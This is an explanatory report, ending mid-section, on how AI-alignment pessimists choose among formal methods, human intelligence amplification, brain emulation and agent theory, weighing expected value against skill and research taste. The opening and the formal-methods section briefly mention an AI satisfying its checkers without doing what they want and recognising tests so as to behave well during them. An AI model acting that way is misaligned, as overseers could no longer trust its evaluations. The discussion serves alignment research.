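# Whether pessimists about AI alignment choose their long-shot research bets by expected value or by prior expertise

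## The four bets and the question of why people choose them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what their makers and users want. It matters most for systems far better than people at planning, science and persuasion, because such a system would be hard to correct once it began to act against its makers. Most alignment research improves the models that companies already train. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a typical plan with two lines of defence. The first is training, in which engineers reward good behaviour and use AI tools to help people judge answers that are too hard to judge unaided. The second is security, in which monitors watch the model and access controls limit what it can use, so that even a model with bad aims does little harm.

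In this report, a pessimist is someone who thinks that present methods of training and overseeing AI will probably fail on systems much smarter than people. Pessimists worry that, because people can reward only the behaviour they can check, a system much cleverer than its checkers may learn to satisfy them without doing what they want. Some pessimists conclude that effort belongs on a long-shot bet, a research programme that its own backers think is unlikely to succeed but pursue because success would remove much of the danger. Four such bets recur: formal methods, human intelligence amplification, whole brain emulation and agent theory. Their backers largely agree about the danger but disagree about which bet deserves the effort.

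### What each bet would build

Formal methods combine mathematical specification with machine-checked proof, here to guarantee that an AI's outputs stay within stated safety limits. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI acts on, say an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen there, such as a ceiling on the probability of a blackout. An AI would propose an action along with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof. Finding a proof can take enormous search, but checking one takes little computation, so people could rely on the result without trusting the AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is a leading backer. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would hold an AI agent to agreed specifications, and ARIA hoped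 to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. The programme has £59m, according to ARIA's programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, and ends in late 2027. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons why its aim has changed: AI advanced faster than expected, and timely international consensus on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme now funds applications, starting with cybersecurity, and proof tools for fleets of AI agents. One project is about containing AI agents, but the general goal is to make society harder to attack, which is more modest than a guarantee covering all powerful AI.

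Human intelligence amplification means making people much better at hard thinking, mainly by biological means, so that they can solve alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that alignment is probably solvable but looks far beyond what today's researchers could manage on the first try that counts. Smarter people might manage it, or might at least design better treaties. The main biological route is reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genomic choices for future children. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level that occurs about once in a trillion people. The possible gains are estimated from polygenic scores, which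 add up the small effects of many genetic variants. A score that explains a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of one third with IQ (the square root of a ninth), so a genome ten standard deviations up on the score should give a gain of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. Existing scores are slightly better than that, but reaching seven standard deviations would still take better scores, stronger selection or parents far above average. The main bottleneck is that nobody fully understands how to give an engineered cell the chemical marks on its DNA that healthy development requires. The most visible centres of the effort are the Berkeley Genomics Project, which is funded by donations, and a yearly Reproductive Frontiers Summit in Berkeley. Technology to link brains to computers attracts much more money. Merge Labs raised $252 million for it in January 2026, as Bloomberg's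 *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported, though Benson-Tilsen doubts that such links would do much for creative philosophical thinking.

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and running a working simulation of it on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that the model must reproduce the brain's internal causal workings, at some chosen level of detail, as well as its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme, in which the hope for safety is that emulated alignment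 researchers could be run faster. Another hope is that emulated people would carry human values into a world of superhuman AI. Michael Andregg (2026) presents the work of the company Eon Systems this way in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Eon's model joins the wiring diagram of a fly's brain to a simulated body, and cannot form long-term memories. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A short companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), puts the cost of an insect-scale project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and a human-scale one at more than $10 billion.

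Agent theory, also known as agent foundations, is the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and agency are. It would produce definitions and theorems. Abram Demski, for instance, studies when a system that modifies itself would keep its original goals. John Wentworth asks whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, which might let people locate a human idea inside an AI and direct the AI toward it. Vanessa Kosoy wants a single mathematical account of agents, both human and AI, that specifies what it means for one to be aligned with another. If this work succeeded, engineers would know which designs stay safe as a system grows more capable, and which cannot, before building any of them. Each of these three lines of work has between one and ten full-time people, and ARIA has provided some of the funding for Kosoy's.

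### A halt first

Most of these programmes need a long time. A child has to grow up before doing any research. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons thinks the first human emulation is likely within the next few decades and gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Many pessimists have shorter timelines, where a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI that can outmatch humanity will arrive.

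Many backers therefore want a halt to AI development first, and offer their bet as a plan for the time gained. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt, and would like humanity to use it for amplification, among other things. Benson-Tilsen argues that delay depends on having such a plan as well, because it "only helps if you have an out". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical assessment from 2026, finds that emulation's safety value lies mostly in a scenario where a global moratorium gives the technology time to mature, and judges that scenario unlikely. ARIA's programme asked for less than a halt, a rule about how powerful AI may operate, but this also needed an international consensus that did not come in time.

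So a bet's prospects depend partly on politics. Two people could agree on every fact about gene editing and still rank reprogenetics very differently because one expects a forty-year halt and the other expects none.

### Expected value and marginal value

The expected value of a bet is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The value in question is usually the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If a bet either succeeds or achieves nothing, the sum has a single term:

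expected value = *p* × *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the bet succeeds, and *R* is the number of percentage points by which success would lower the chance of catastrophe.

Suppose Bet A has a 2% chance of success and would lower the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, so its expected value is 1 point. Bet B has a 10% chance of success and would lower it by 5 points, so its expected value is half a point. In this invented example, Bet A has twice the expected value of Bet B, although it is a fifth as likely to work.

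A person deciding where to work needs a different number, the marginal value, which is how much one more person or dollar adds to a bet. Suppose Bet A already employs hundreds of people, and one more ordinary recruit would raise its chance of success from 2% to 2.001%, adding 0.0005 points of expected value. Bet B has ten people, and the same recruit would raise its chance from 10% to 10.2%, adding 0.01 points. The recruit does twenty times as much good in Bet B, even though Bet A is worth more overall.

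Now suppose Bet A is a genetics project and the recruit is a geneticist who would achieve thirty times as much there as an ordinary newcomer. Her marginal value in Bet A rises to 0.015 points. She would still add only 0.01 points in Bet B, where she is an ordinary newcomer, so she should join Bet A.

Skill changes how much a person's work moves *p*, so it belongs in the expected-value calculation. "She chose by expected value" and "she chose by expertise" can therefore both be true, and someone who calculates honestly will often end up in the field they trained in. But a large enough difference between the bets can outweigh skill. If ordinary work in Bet B had been worth a hundred times as much as ordinary work in Bet A, the geneticist's thirtyfold advantage would have been too small, and she should have retrained. There is therefore a real dispute about how much the bets differ compared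 with how much people differ in their ability to help each one.

### Three questions that run together

Arguments about long-shot bets often slide between three questions:

- Which bet is best for the world?
- Which bet is best for a given person to work on?
- What caused that person to choose it?

The geneticist could believe that some other bet deserves most of the world's money and still be right to work on genetics. She could also be right by accident, if she would have gone into genetics whatever the numbers were and learned of the argument about marginal value only afterwards. The argument would be just as good in that case, but it wouldn't explain her choice.

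The reasons people now give for a bet may not be the reasons they chose it, even when they are candid. Schons writes that the wish to limit harms from advanced AI was the main motive for starting research on emulation. Schons is now less certain that emulation would help with alignment, and supports it mainly as a tool for science and medicine. A reader who saw only the current case for emulation would guess wrongly why the research began. It is also a mistake to treat an unflattering motive, such as fondness for one's old subject, as evidence against the bet. The motives of reprogenetics' backers, for example, don't determine whether it will produce people who can solve alignment.

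There are three competing explanations for why people choose their bets. One is that they choose based on their beliefs about the problem. Someone who thinks safety can be written down as mathematics chooses formal methods, and someone who thinks no living researcher is clever enough chooses amplification. If this is right, people who change their minds about the problem should change bets, and people from different professions who share the same beliefs should tend to choose the same bet.

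Another explanation is that people sensibly choose bets that suit their skills. They follow comparative advantage, doing the work where they have the greatest edge over others, or the smallest disadvantage. They may also rely on research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches will be fruitful before there is proof. A mathematician, for example, would work on agent theory because she can contribute there. Comparative advantage alone gives her no reason to think agent theory is the best bet for a biologist or a donor, and she should be able to say so.

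The least flattering explanation is that people prefer familiar tools and justify the preference afterwards. This would be motivated reasoning, in which people steer their reasoning towards a conclusion they already want to reach. The mathematician would then tend to rank agent theory first for the whole world as well as for herself, and would keep ranking it first after her original arguments for it had failed.

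Each explanation can account for mathematicians clustering on mathematical bets, even the one about beliefs, since mathematical training may teach someone what proofs can do. Counting who works on which bet therefore won't show which explanation is right. People who left their own field for a bet that needed different skills are more informative, as are people who stayed in their field while recommending that the money go elsewhere.

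## The view that choices follow from beliefs about the problem

On the most charitable account, each backer used their own beliefs about AI to judge which long-shot bet would most lower the chance of catastrophe, then went to work on it. The backers' own arguments are the support for this account. If each argument leads from the stated beliefs to the stated bet, then differences in belief are enough to explain why pessimists disagree, without appealing to habit or fondness for old tools.

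### Amplification, and why by genes

Benson-Tilsen has given the most explicit argument of this kind. He makes it across several essays, chiefly *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* and his *FAQ* (2026) on whether superhuman AI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Superhuman AI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first.
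2. Alignment allows one try, because a failure leaves nobody to make a second. Researchers therefore have to understand the problem in theory before they build.
3. Alignment lacks good ideas, and money alone won't produce them.
4. People now alive won't have those ideas in the few decades available.
5. People about seven standard deviations above the mean might have them, or might find some other way out.
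6. Reprogenetics can produce many such people, and there is a fair chance that they will have time to grow up.

The figure of seven standard deviations depends on the size of the world's population. About one person in a billion is at six, so roughly eight people alive today should be at that level, but almost certainly nobody is at seven. Benson-Tilsen stops at seven because larger changes to how humans are made would add risk. He wants many such people because geneticists can measure IQ but can't easily measure wisdom, sanity or persistence. Those qualities would have to turn up by chance, and in a large enough group some people should have all of them as well as a high IQ.

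The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5, which are in tension because the problem has to be too hard for every living person and yet solvable by people somewhat cleverer. Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment soon to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon in 15 years. But the Greeks already had clever people, and a few hundred geniuses would not have produced in 15 years the two thousand years of accumulated physics and engineering that the Greeks lacked. As a fallback, he argues that amplified people who couldn't solve alignment might still find a way to keep a ban on superhuman AI in force, or make enough progress on disease and poverty that fewer people would want to risk building it.

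Emulation could also produce smarter minds, and Benson-Tilsen grants that it has advantages, since experimenters could speed up an emulation, copy it, look inside it and try out changes. He thinks emulation would take longer than reprogenetics, but his main objection is that developing it would be dangerous.

One danger of simulating a brain is value drift. Engineers would copy what they could measure and fill in the rest with whatever made the simulation work. Much of what people want and care about depends on regions below the cortex, which are harder to model accurately because their structure is more varied. A project might therefore reproduce human thinking but not human values. Reprogenetics modifies a normal human brain, which leaves less to fill in.

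The other danger is partial success. A project that understood half of how the brain thinks could give that knowledge to AI developers, whose software, unlike a brain, isn't limited in size by a skull. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), expected superhuman AI substantially sooner if engineers could start by remixing emulated brains. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the same objection more starkly. It argues that solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of it would be bad, and a project that makes progress will more likely end up in the bad range.

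This changes the expected-value sum. The simple formula, *p* × *R*, assumed that a failed bet does no harm. If a bet can also do damage by getting partway, the sum needs another term:

expected value = *p* × *R* − *q* × *H*

Here *q* is the chance that the project stops partway, and *H* is the number of percentage points by which its partial results would raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, for example, that an emulation project has a 1% chance of full success, which would lower the chance of catastrophe by 40 points, and a 20% chance of partial success, which would raise it by 3 points. The expected value is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 points, so nobody should fund it. If partial success would raise the chance of catastrophe by only 1 point, the expected value is +0.2. Two people who disagree only about how useful half an emulation would be to an AI company should therefore disagree about whether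 to do the work.

Benson-Tilsen also says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join a project to amplify adult intelligence if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades too. Billions of living people already provide data on which genes are associated with intelligence, whereas a new treatment for adult brains yields one data point per volunteer, after perhaps a year.

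### MIRI's version

Yudkowsky and Soares support the same bet for slightly different reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on alignment long before the current AI boom. They argue against leaving the alignment work to AI, as researchers who feel out of their depth naturally hope to do, because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They consider smarter humans safer helpers because humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic social motives as everyone else.

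Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight than Benson-Tilsen on raw cleverness and more on knowing when one is wrong. Alchemists sincerely believed that they were close to making gold. On their view, alignment researchers are in a similar position, because a researcher's confidence in an idea is weak evidence that it will work. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might catch themselves rationalising, and might reach the point where the plans they expect to succeed do succeed. This is a guess about how judgement grows with intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no evidence for it.

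Yudkowsky and Soares are also less committed to the bet than Benson-Tilsen, who called amplification the only way forward for humanity. They call it the most promising of several options, say that it may not work, and insist that it can work only after AI development is shut down, with years or decades for the amplified researchers to do their work.

The two versions also differ on who gets amplified, which matters for the claim about shared motives. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen, visibly altruistic team working in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, because restricting it would be impractical and wrong. With open access, "pre-aligned" can only mean as well-meaning as people in general, including those now racing to build superhuman AI.

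### Formal methods

The case for formal methods begins with the limits of testing. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can only try the inputs they think of, and a sufficiently capable AI might recognise a test and behave well during it. Dalrymple and colleagues want better theory to make AI safer, as it did bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

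Their guarantee needs a world model, a specification and a checkable proof. The proof is the part AI can most plausibly supply. The bet could fail on the model or the specification, because even a perfect proof guarantees nothing if the model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee accounts for errors in the model, but it can weaken quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error chance of 0.1% per step, it is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

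They also argue that an AI able to take over the world would have to predict it well enough to carry out long plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but it shows only that such a model could exist inside an AI, not that people could read and audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this for human behaviour, where they doubt that any model could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe under all of them. The checker would then presumably forbid many useful actions that are dangerous only if people behave very oddly.

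Specification is even harder. Engineers already write safety specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is difficult to make precise. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way of reading an AI's beliefs.

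Dalrymple's original thesis for the ARIA programme adds a political premise. In a simple game-theory model, rival developers would do better to cooperate and wait than to race if researchers could show that guaranteed systems would make it safe to release superhuman AI in under 15 years, and would earn more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Someone who thinks the work needs 30 years, or that companies would never give up so much profit, can accept all the claims about proofs and still reject the bet.

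### Emulation

Backers of emulation hope to get an AI with human values without anyone having to write those values down. Schons began with roughly this idea, that AI models might act more in line with human values if people could put their own brains' thought and behaviour into them. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expresses the hope that an emulation would protect the person it came from and wouldn't want any of its improved successors to harm her. The author is confident of this but declines to defend it, having never seen a solid argument to the contrary. The author concedes that someone could drive an emulation insane, for example by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it, but thinks any competent plan would avoid this.

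The disagreement with Benson-Tilsen is mostly about how accurate an emulation has to be before it seems to work, which is a question for neuroscience. A perfect copy of a kind person would presumably be kind, at least at first, but Benson-Tilsen worries that the first working emulations won't be perfect copies.

They also disagree about whether an emulation needs the brain's slow chemistry. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* gives the standard argument that an emulation can leave out most of it, including the marks on DNA and the networks that switch genes on and off, because people react faster than these processes work. Benson-Tilsen thinks that processes lasting more than about five seconds are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters, and that nobody knows much about them. Reaction times are weak evidence here because they come from quick tasks like catching a ball. Alignment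 research takes years, and the emulation would also have to include whatever changes in a researcher's brain over that time.

### Agent theory

The case for agent theory shares several premises with the case for amplification. If the first attempt at superhuman AI has to go right, somebody needs to know beforehand which designs are safe, and that takes a theory. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that amplified researchers might produce a theory of intelligence that works for alignment on the first try. Yudkowsky and Soares's example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. Demski, Wentworth and Kosoy are attempting this sort of work now, without amplification.

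Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) gives a further reason to prefer theory to experiment, although the essay is about human intelligence amplification (HIA). He writes that most of the important problems will appear only in real superhuman AI, so tests on today's systems reveal little. He says progress tends to consist of learning why some approach can't work, and compares this to P versus NP, an open question in computer science where researchers have ruled out whole families of proofs without finding one that succeeds. Each such result narrows the search, but newcomers have to understand most of them before contributing, so adding people speeds the work up only a little.

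Agent theory also has practical advantages. It needs no laboratory, it doesn't have to wait for children to grow up, and other bets could use its results. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy's mathematics as one possible tool for handling uncertainty about what people will do, and the problem they face in reading an AI's beliefs is close to what Wentworth studies. The main argument against agent theory is again the comparison with the alchemists. Without experiments to correct them, theorists could spend decades on definitions that seem deep but describe nothing anyone builds.

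### The beliefs that decide between the bets

The arguments disagree on a few points. Timelines matter most for amplification. Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics would be almost totally useless if superhuman AI came within 15 years. He works on it because he thinks confidence in such an early date is unjustified (in 2023 his median was around 2075). A halt can substitute for a long timeline. He argues that if amplification is the only lasting way out, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

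A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises a good objection to the belief that human ability is the bottleneck. Millions of people have IQs above 145, and almost none of them work on the danger from AI, even now that everyone has heard of it. Perhaps intelligence has little to do with seeing what matters and acting on it. If so, much smarter people might be no better at guiding humanity through the danger, and could create new problems. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that people with amplified intelligence could solve alignment if they chose to work on it.

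| Belief | Bet it favours | What follows if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is several decades away, or a halt can delay it that long | Amplification, and emulation if the delay is long enough | Both probably arrive too late |
| Developers and governments would agree to wait for guaranteed systems | Formal methods, as a guarantee for powerful AI | Formal methods can still make software and infrastructure harder to attack |
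| People can specify safety and audit a model of the world | Formal methods | The missing concepts have to come first, which favours agent theory |
| Alignment needs a theory, and living researchers can find it in time | Agent theory | If they aren't clever enough, amplification; if theory isn't needed, ordinary alignment research |
| An emulation would keep human values, and work towards it wouldn't speed up AI much | Emulation | Reprogenetics is the safer way to get cleverer minds |

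Choosing a bet takes a combination of these beliefs. Someone who expects a 50-year halt, doubts that anyone can specify safety and thinks living researchers aren't up to the job should back amplification or emulation. The choice between those two then depends on the belief in the last row of the table. Short timelines leave less time for emulation, but someone who thinks AI companies are already close to succeeding also has less reason to fear that brain research will show them how.

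People with the same beliefs don't always have to choose the same bet. TsviBT's 2023 essay describes a group of funders who all believe, correctly, that superhuman AI will probably come soon. Each one pays for the projects that help soonest, and projects that would help in 30 years get nothing. One more funder who shares the belief might then do more good with a slow project. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* recommends a similar spread, with work that would be useful if superhuman AI came next year and work that would be useful if it came after 2040. This reasoning about marginal value makes the belief account harder to test, because a backer whose bet doesn't match their timelines may be filling a gap left by other funders.

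### Where the beliefs come from

The account so far starts from people's beliefs about AI, but one likely source of those beliefs is their professional training. Someone who has spent a career proving things about programs has seen proof solve many problems, and may expect it to solve AI safety too. Their beliefs would then lead to their bet, as the account says, but their prior expertise would still determine the choice by shaping those beliefs.

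In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues cite existing theoretical proposals to show that people might be able to define harm and causation precisely. Some of these proposals come from Joseph Halpern, one of the paper's authors. Halpern may well know better than almost anyone how far such definitions can go, but he is also one of the people most likely to overrate them, and a reader can't tell from the citation which effect is larger.

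Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* describes Benson-Tilsen as a mathematician who spent seven years on alignment at MIRI and concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve it, and that nobody is. Seven years of trying is better evidence than most of his critics have, but it is mainly evidence about the approaches he tried, and much weaker evidence that nobody alive can solve the problem. Still, the belief led him away from mathematics and towards stem cells, which is hard to explain as a preference for methods he already knew.

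Other cases are less clear because the researchers' purpose changed but their method did not. Ammann's revised thesis for the ARIA programme cites faster AI progress as the reason for moving £18 million from training AI models to building proof tools. The plan changed because a belief changed, as the account predicts, but the money stayed within formal methods. Schons likewise kept working on emulation after becoming less certain that it would help with alignment.

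A defender can reply that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Assuming otherwise is the genetic fallacy. If Halpern's definitions of harm work, they work no matter who wrote them, and anyone can check. This reply is good when people can evaluate the arguments themselves, but much weaker when they have to rely on the expert's word, as donors and new researchers often do.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of proof specialists would believe safety can be specified if it can, and 80% would believe it even if it can't. Hearing this belief from one of them should multiply a listener's odds by 90/80, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. If the figures for biologists are 40% and 10%, hearing it from a biologist should multiply the odds by four. A belief that goes against someone's training is therefore stronger evidence than one that fits it. It also follows that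 a backer can sincerely maximise expected value even though their ranking of bets came from their training.

### A backer argues against the bet

If beliefs drive the choice, backers ought to care whether their beliefs are wrong. Benson-Tilsen has published two essays that test his own. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that amplifying human intelligence lowers the danger from AI. He admits that he had always taken this for granted and wrote out the case after people questioned it. One of his reasons is deference to Yudkowsky. His shortest argument is a reversal test. Making people less intelligent surely wouldn't make the world safer, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level were the best one, so more intelligence is probably better. He also argues that building a safe AI takes more understanding than building a lethal one, so more intelligence should help the careful side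 more.

*HIA and X-risk part 2: Why it hurts* argues against that conclusion. It asks whether amplification would speed up dangerous work more than protective work. Benson-Tilsen divides research on making AI more powerful into "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, and "Blue" research, which looks for fundamentally new ideas. Governments can detect the data centres that Red research needs, but Blue research can be done on ordinary computers. Blue research also depends more on difficult ideas, so amplification would help it a great deal. One of Benson-Tilsen's own premises is that a shortage of ideas holds back alignment, but that shortage may also be holding back the most uncontrollable route to superhuman AI. Regulation, meanwhile, depends on persuading people and negotiating with them, and cleverer children would do little to speed that up.

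Even an equal boost might not help. If alignment needs 40 more years of work and superhuman AI needs 20, amplification that doubles the speed of both would cut those times to 20 and 10 years. AI would still come first, and it would arrive a decade sooner. Benson-Tilsen suspects that capabilities research would gain more anyway, because its researchers can run many experiments in parallel and combine the results. People might also become more capable without becoming wiser.

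Part 1 gives a general answer to worries of this kind. If society turns clever people towards dangerous work, then fixing society is itself a hard problem that will take more brainpower to solve. The trouble is that this answer works against nearly any objection. Whatever harm amplification might do, the remedy is more amplification, so it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the bet. Part 2 is the better test, because Benson-Tilsen looks for reasons that could change his mind and asks readers which ones would change theirs.

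Benson-Tilsen warns that he doesn't believe many of the objections as he states them, though some give him "real pause". He kept working on reprogenetics, and his later *FAQ* openly collects arguments on one side only. This is consistent with honest belief, since a person can look hard for a fatal objection and not find one. But nearly everything in "Why it hurts" compares amplification with a world without it, so a reader convinced that amplification does more good than harm would still not know whether he should work on it or on agent theory.

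## The view that people are right to choose by skill and research taste

Someone convinced that amplification is worth doing still has to decide whether to work on it themselves, and that depends partly on what they are good at. People who choose a bet by skill may therefore be maximising expected value. In the strongest version of this argument, they hardly need to compare the bets at all.

The argument starts from how little anyone knows about each bet's value. Suppose a mathematician thinks that one of two bets, agent theory and emulation, is worth ten times as much as the other, but has no idea which. The two bets then have the same expected value, so if she would achieve five times as much in agent theory, she should choose it on the basis of her skill alone.

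Skill can outweigh even fairly strong evidence about which bet is better. Suppose the better bet has a value of 10 and the worse one a value of 1, and the mathematician is 90% sure that emulation is better. An ordinary recruit should then expect 9.1 from emulation (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1) and 1.9 from agent theory. The mathematician's fivefold advantage in agent theory raises that 1.9 to 9.5, so she should still choose it, though by a small margin. She also has better evidence about herself than about the bets, because she has spent years testing whether she can prove theorems, while nobody has yet found out whether theorems about agents will make superhuman AI safe.

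The weak point of the argument is the factor of ten. Many pessimists think the bets they rejected are close to worthless, or even harmful, and no realistic advantage in skill makes up for that. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation research is dangerous, so he would have no reason to do it however good he was at it. The argument works best for someone choosing among bets they can't confidently rank.

### Comparative advantage

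A person's best subject isn't always the one they should work on, because it also matters who else is available. Suppose that agent theory and reprogenetics each have money for one more researcher. Ana and Ben are both mathematicians, but Ana has also spent some years in a genetics laboratory. These invented figures show how much each would lower the chance of catastrophe, in hundredths of a percentage point:

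| | Agent theory | Reprogenetics |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 |

Ana is better than Ben at both agent theory and reprogenetics, and she is better at theory than at genetics. But if she takes the theory job and Ben takes the genetics job, they add 13 in total, compared with 17 if they swap. Ana is only 25% better than Ben at theory but three times as good at genetics, so her comparative advantage is in genetics and his is in theory.

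This result depends on each bet having only one job. If agent theory could use both of them at full value, they would add 18 there, and neither should work on genetics. Comparative advantage matters when a bet has limited room, or when each extra person adds less than the one before.

Choosing by comparative advantage can therefore mean leaving one's field. If there are already plenty of mathematicians, one who also knows some biology should often work on biology, even if she is better at mathematics. To work this out, she would need to know who else is looking for work and what they could do, and people deciding alone seldom know this.

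### Footholds from other fields

In the example, Ben is a little worse than Ana at theory. On the hardest parts of alignment, the differences between people may be much larger, because most people can't get started. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth describes newcomers who reach the core of a problem, see no way to begin and drift back to something easier. The most notable exceptions he has met are physicists, who tend to see ways to start as soon as they understand the hard parts.

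In reply to a reader, Wentworth said that physicists do well mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. Wentworth thinks they need high intelligence too, but doesn't consider it the main reason. Someone with a broad technical background can notice that part of the problem resembles something they already know, and then try the tools that worked there. For example, a physicist who wonders how a mind reduces a complicated world to a few concepts might think of temperature, a single number that summarises the motion of countless molecules, and try the mathematics that connects temperature to that motion.

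Wentworth's advice on recruitment follows from this. He says alignment has drawn its newcomers mainly from university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These clubs supply fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He would rather recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, a researcher in a temporary job after a doctorate. He cares about skill, not the certificate, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. But he thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, brings less general technical skill than one in physics. He has tried to train people without this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

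The evidence for this view is one person's experience, and it has a selection problem. Wentworth had in mind the sort of people who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Anyone who goes to such a conference has probably already found something in the problem to work on. Physicists who looked at alignment, saw nothing to work on and went back to physics wouldn't have been there. Finding a way to start on the problem is also easier than knowing whether it will lead to progress, and someone could spend years on an analogy with physics without making any AI safer.

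If Wentworth is right, people should choose by skill, but they don't have to stay in their own subject. A physicist who takes up agent theory brings her methods with her. The same methods might also help with brain emulation, where someone has to work out which physical details of a brain matter. Her training rules out some bets, but she still has to choose among the rest.

### Research taste

Expertise also includes research taste. If an experienced researcher's hunches are reliable, her liking for a bet is some evidence that it will succeed, and she would lose information by ignoring it.

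People disagree about what taste consists of in a field with no settled methods. One reader of Wentworth's post doubted that alignment is hard in the way physics is hard. This reader thought it requires, among other things, judging for oneself whether an idea makes sense, inventing new concepts, moving easily between details and the larger structure, and noticing when one is confused. The most important requirement was a willingness to stay confused for a long time, as Einstein did for about ten years before he arrived at special relativity. These qualities are not particular to physicists. Another reader liked the idea but had yet to see promising work from people with these qualities who weren't also visibly very clever.

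People probably acquire taste mainly by making guesses and seeing how they turn out. A doctoral student picks a problem, works on it for a year or two and learns whether it was a good choice. A supervisor who has done this many times can pass on some of what she learned. Wentworth recommends practising on unsolved problems, preferably outside AI. Many such problems can be finished, so the student learns whether her hunch was right. Nobody has had this kind of practice with the alignment of superhuman AI, because nobody has built such a system and seen which research helped.

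Taste in agent theory involves two judgments. The first is whether a conjecture looks provable or a definition will be easy to work with. Theorists get constant feedback on this because their proofs succeed or fail, so a mathematician's taste should carry over almost intact. The second is whether the finished theorem would make anyone safer, which experience in pure mathematics doesn't train people to judge. A critic of Wentworth's post complains that agent theorists have no reliable sign that they are approaching something useful rather than producing attractive mathematics.

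The other bets give more feedback along the way. Formal-methods researchers can see whether attackers still break into software they have verified. Biologists can see whether an edited cell develops normally, and neuroscientists can compare a simulated fly with a real one. Their taste about these steps can improve with practice. But like agent theorists, they have not tested whether the finished technology would prevent a catastrophe.

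Taste can mislead experts even in a field where results come quickly. Another of Wentworth's readers recalls that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that an important paper on scaling laws went almost unnoticed when it came out. The paper showed that language models improve predictably as they grow, but making a model bigger didn't seem like a new idea. Some specialists in language and computer vision insisted that neural networks were missing the essence of the problem. A few researchers did see how important scaling was, so good taste existed, but an outsider would have had trouble telling who had it and would have been misled by consulting the people with the longest training.

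### The danger of an irrelevant problem

Thane Ruthenis, who works on a theory of how minds represent the world, objects to giving personal fit too much weight. Ruthenis argues that people who end up on an irrelevant problem because it suited them have no impact, however well they do the work. Struggling with a problem that matters still achieves something, and a new speciality may turn out to be easier to learn than expected.

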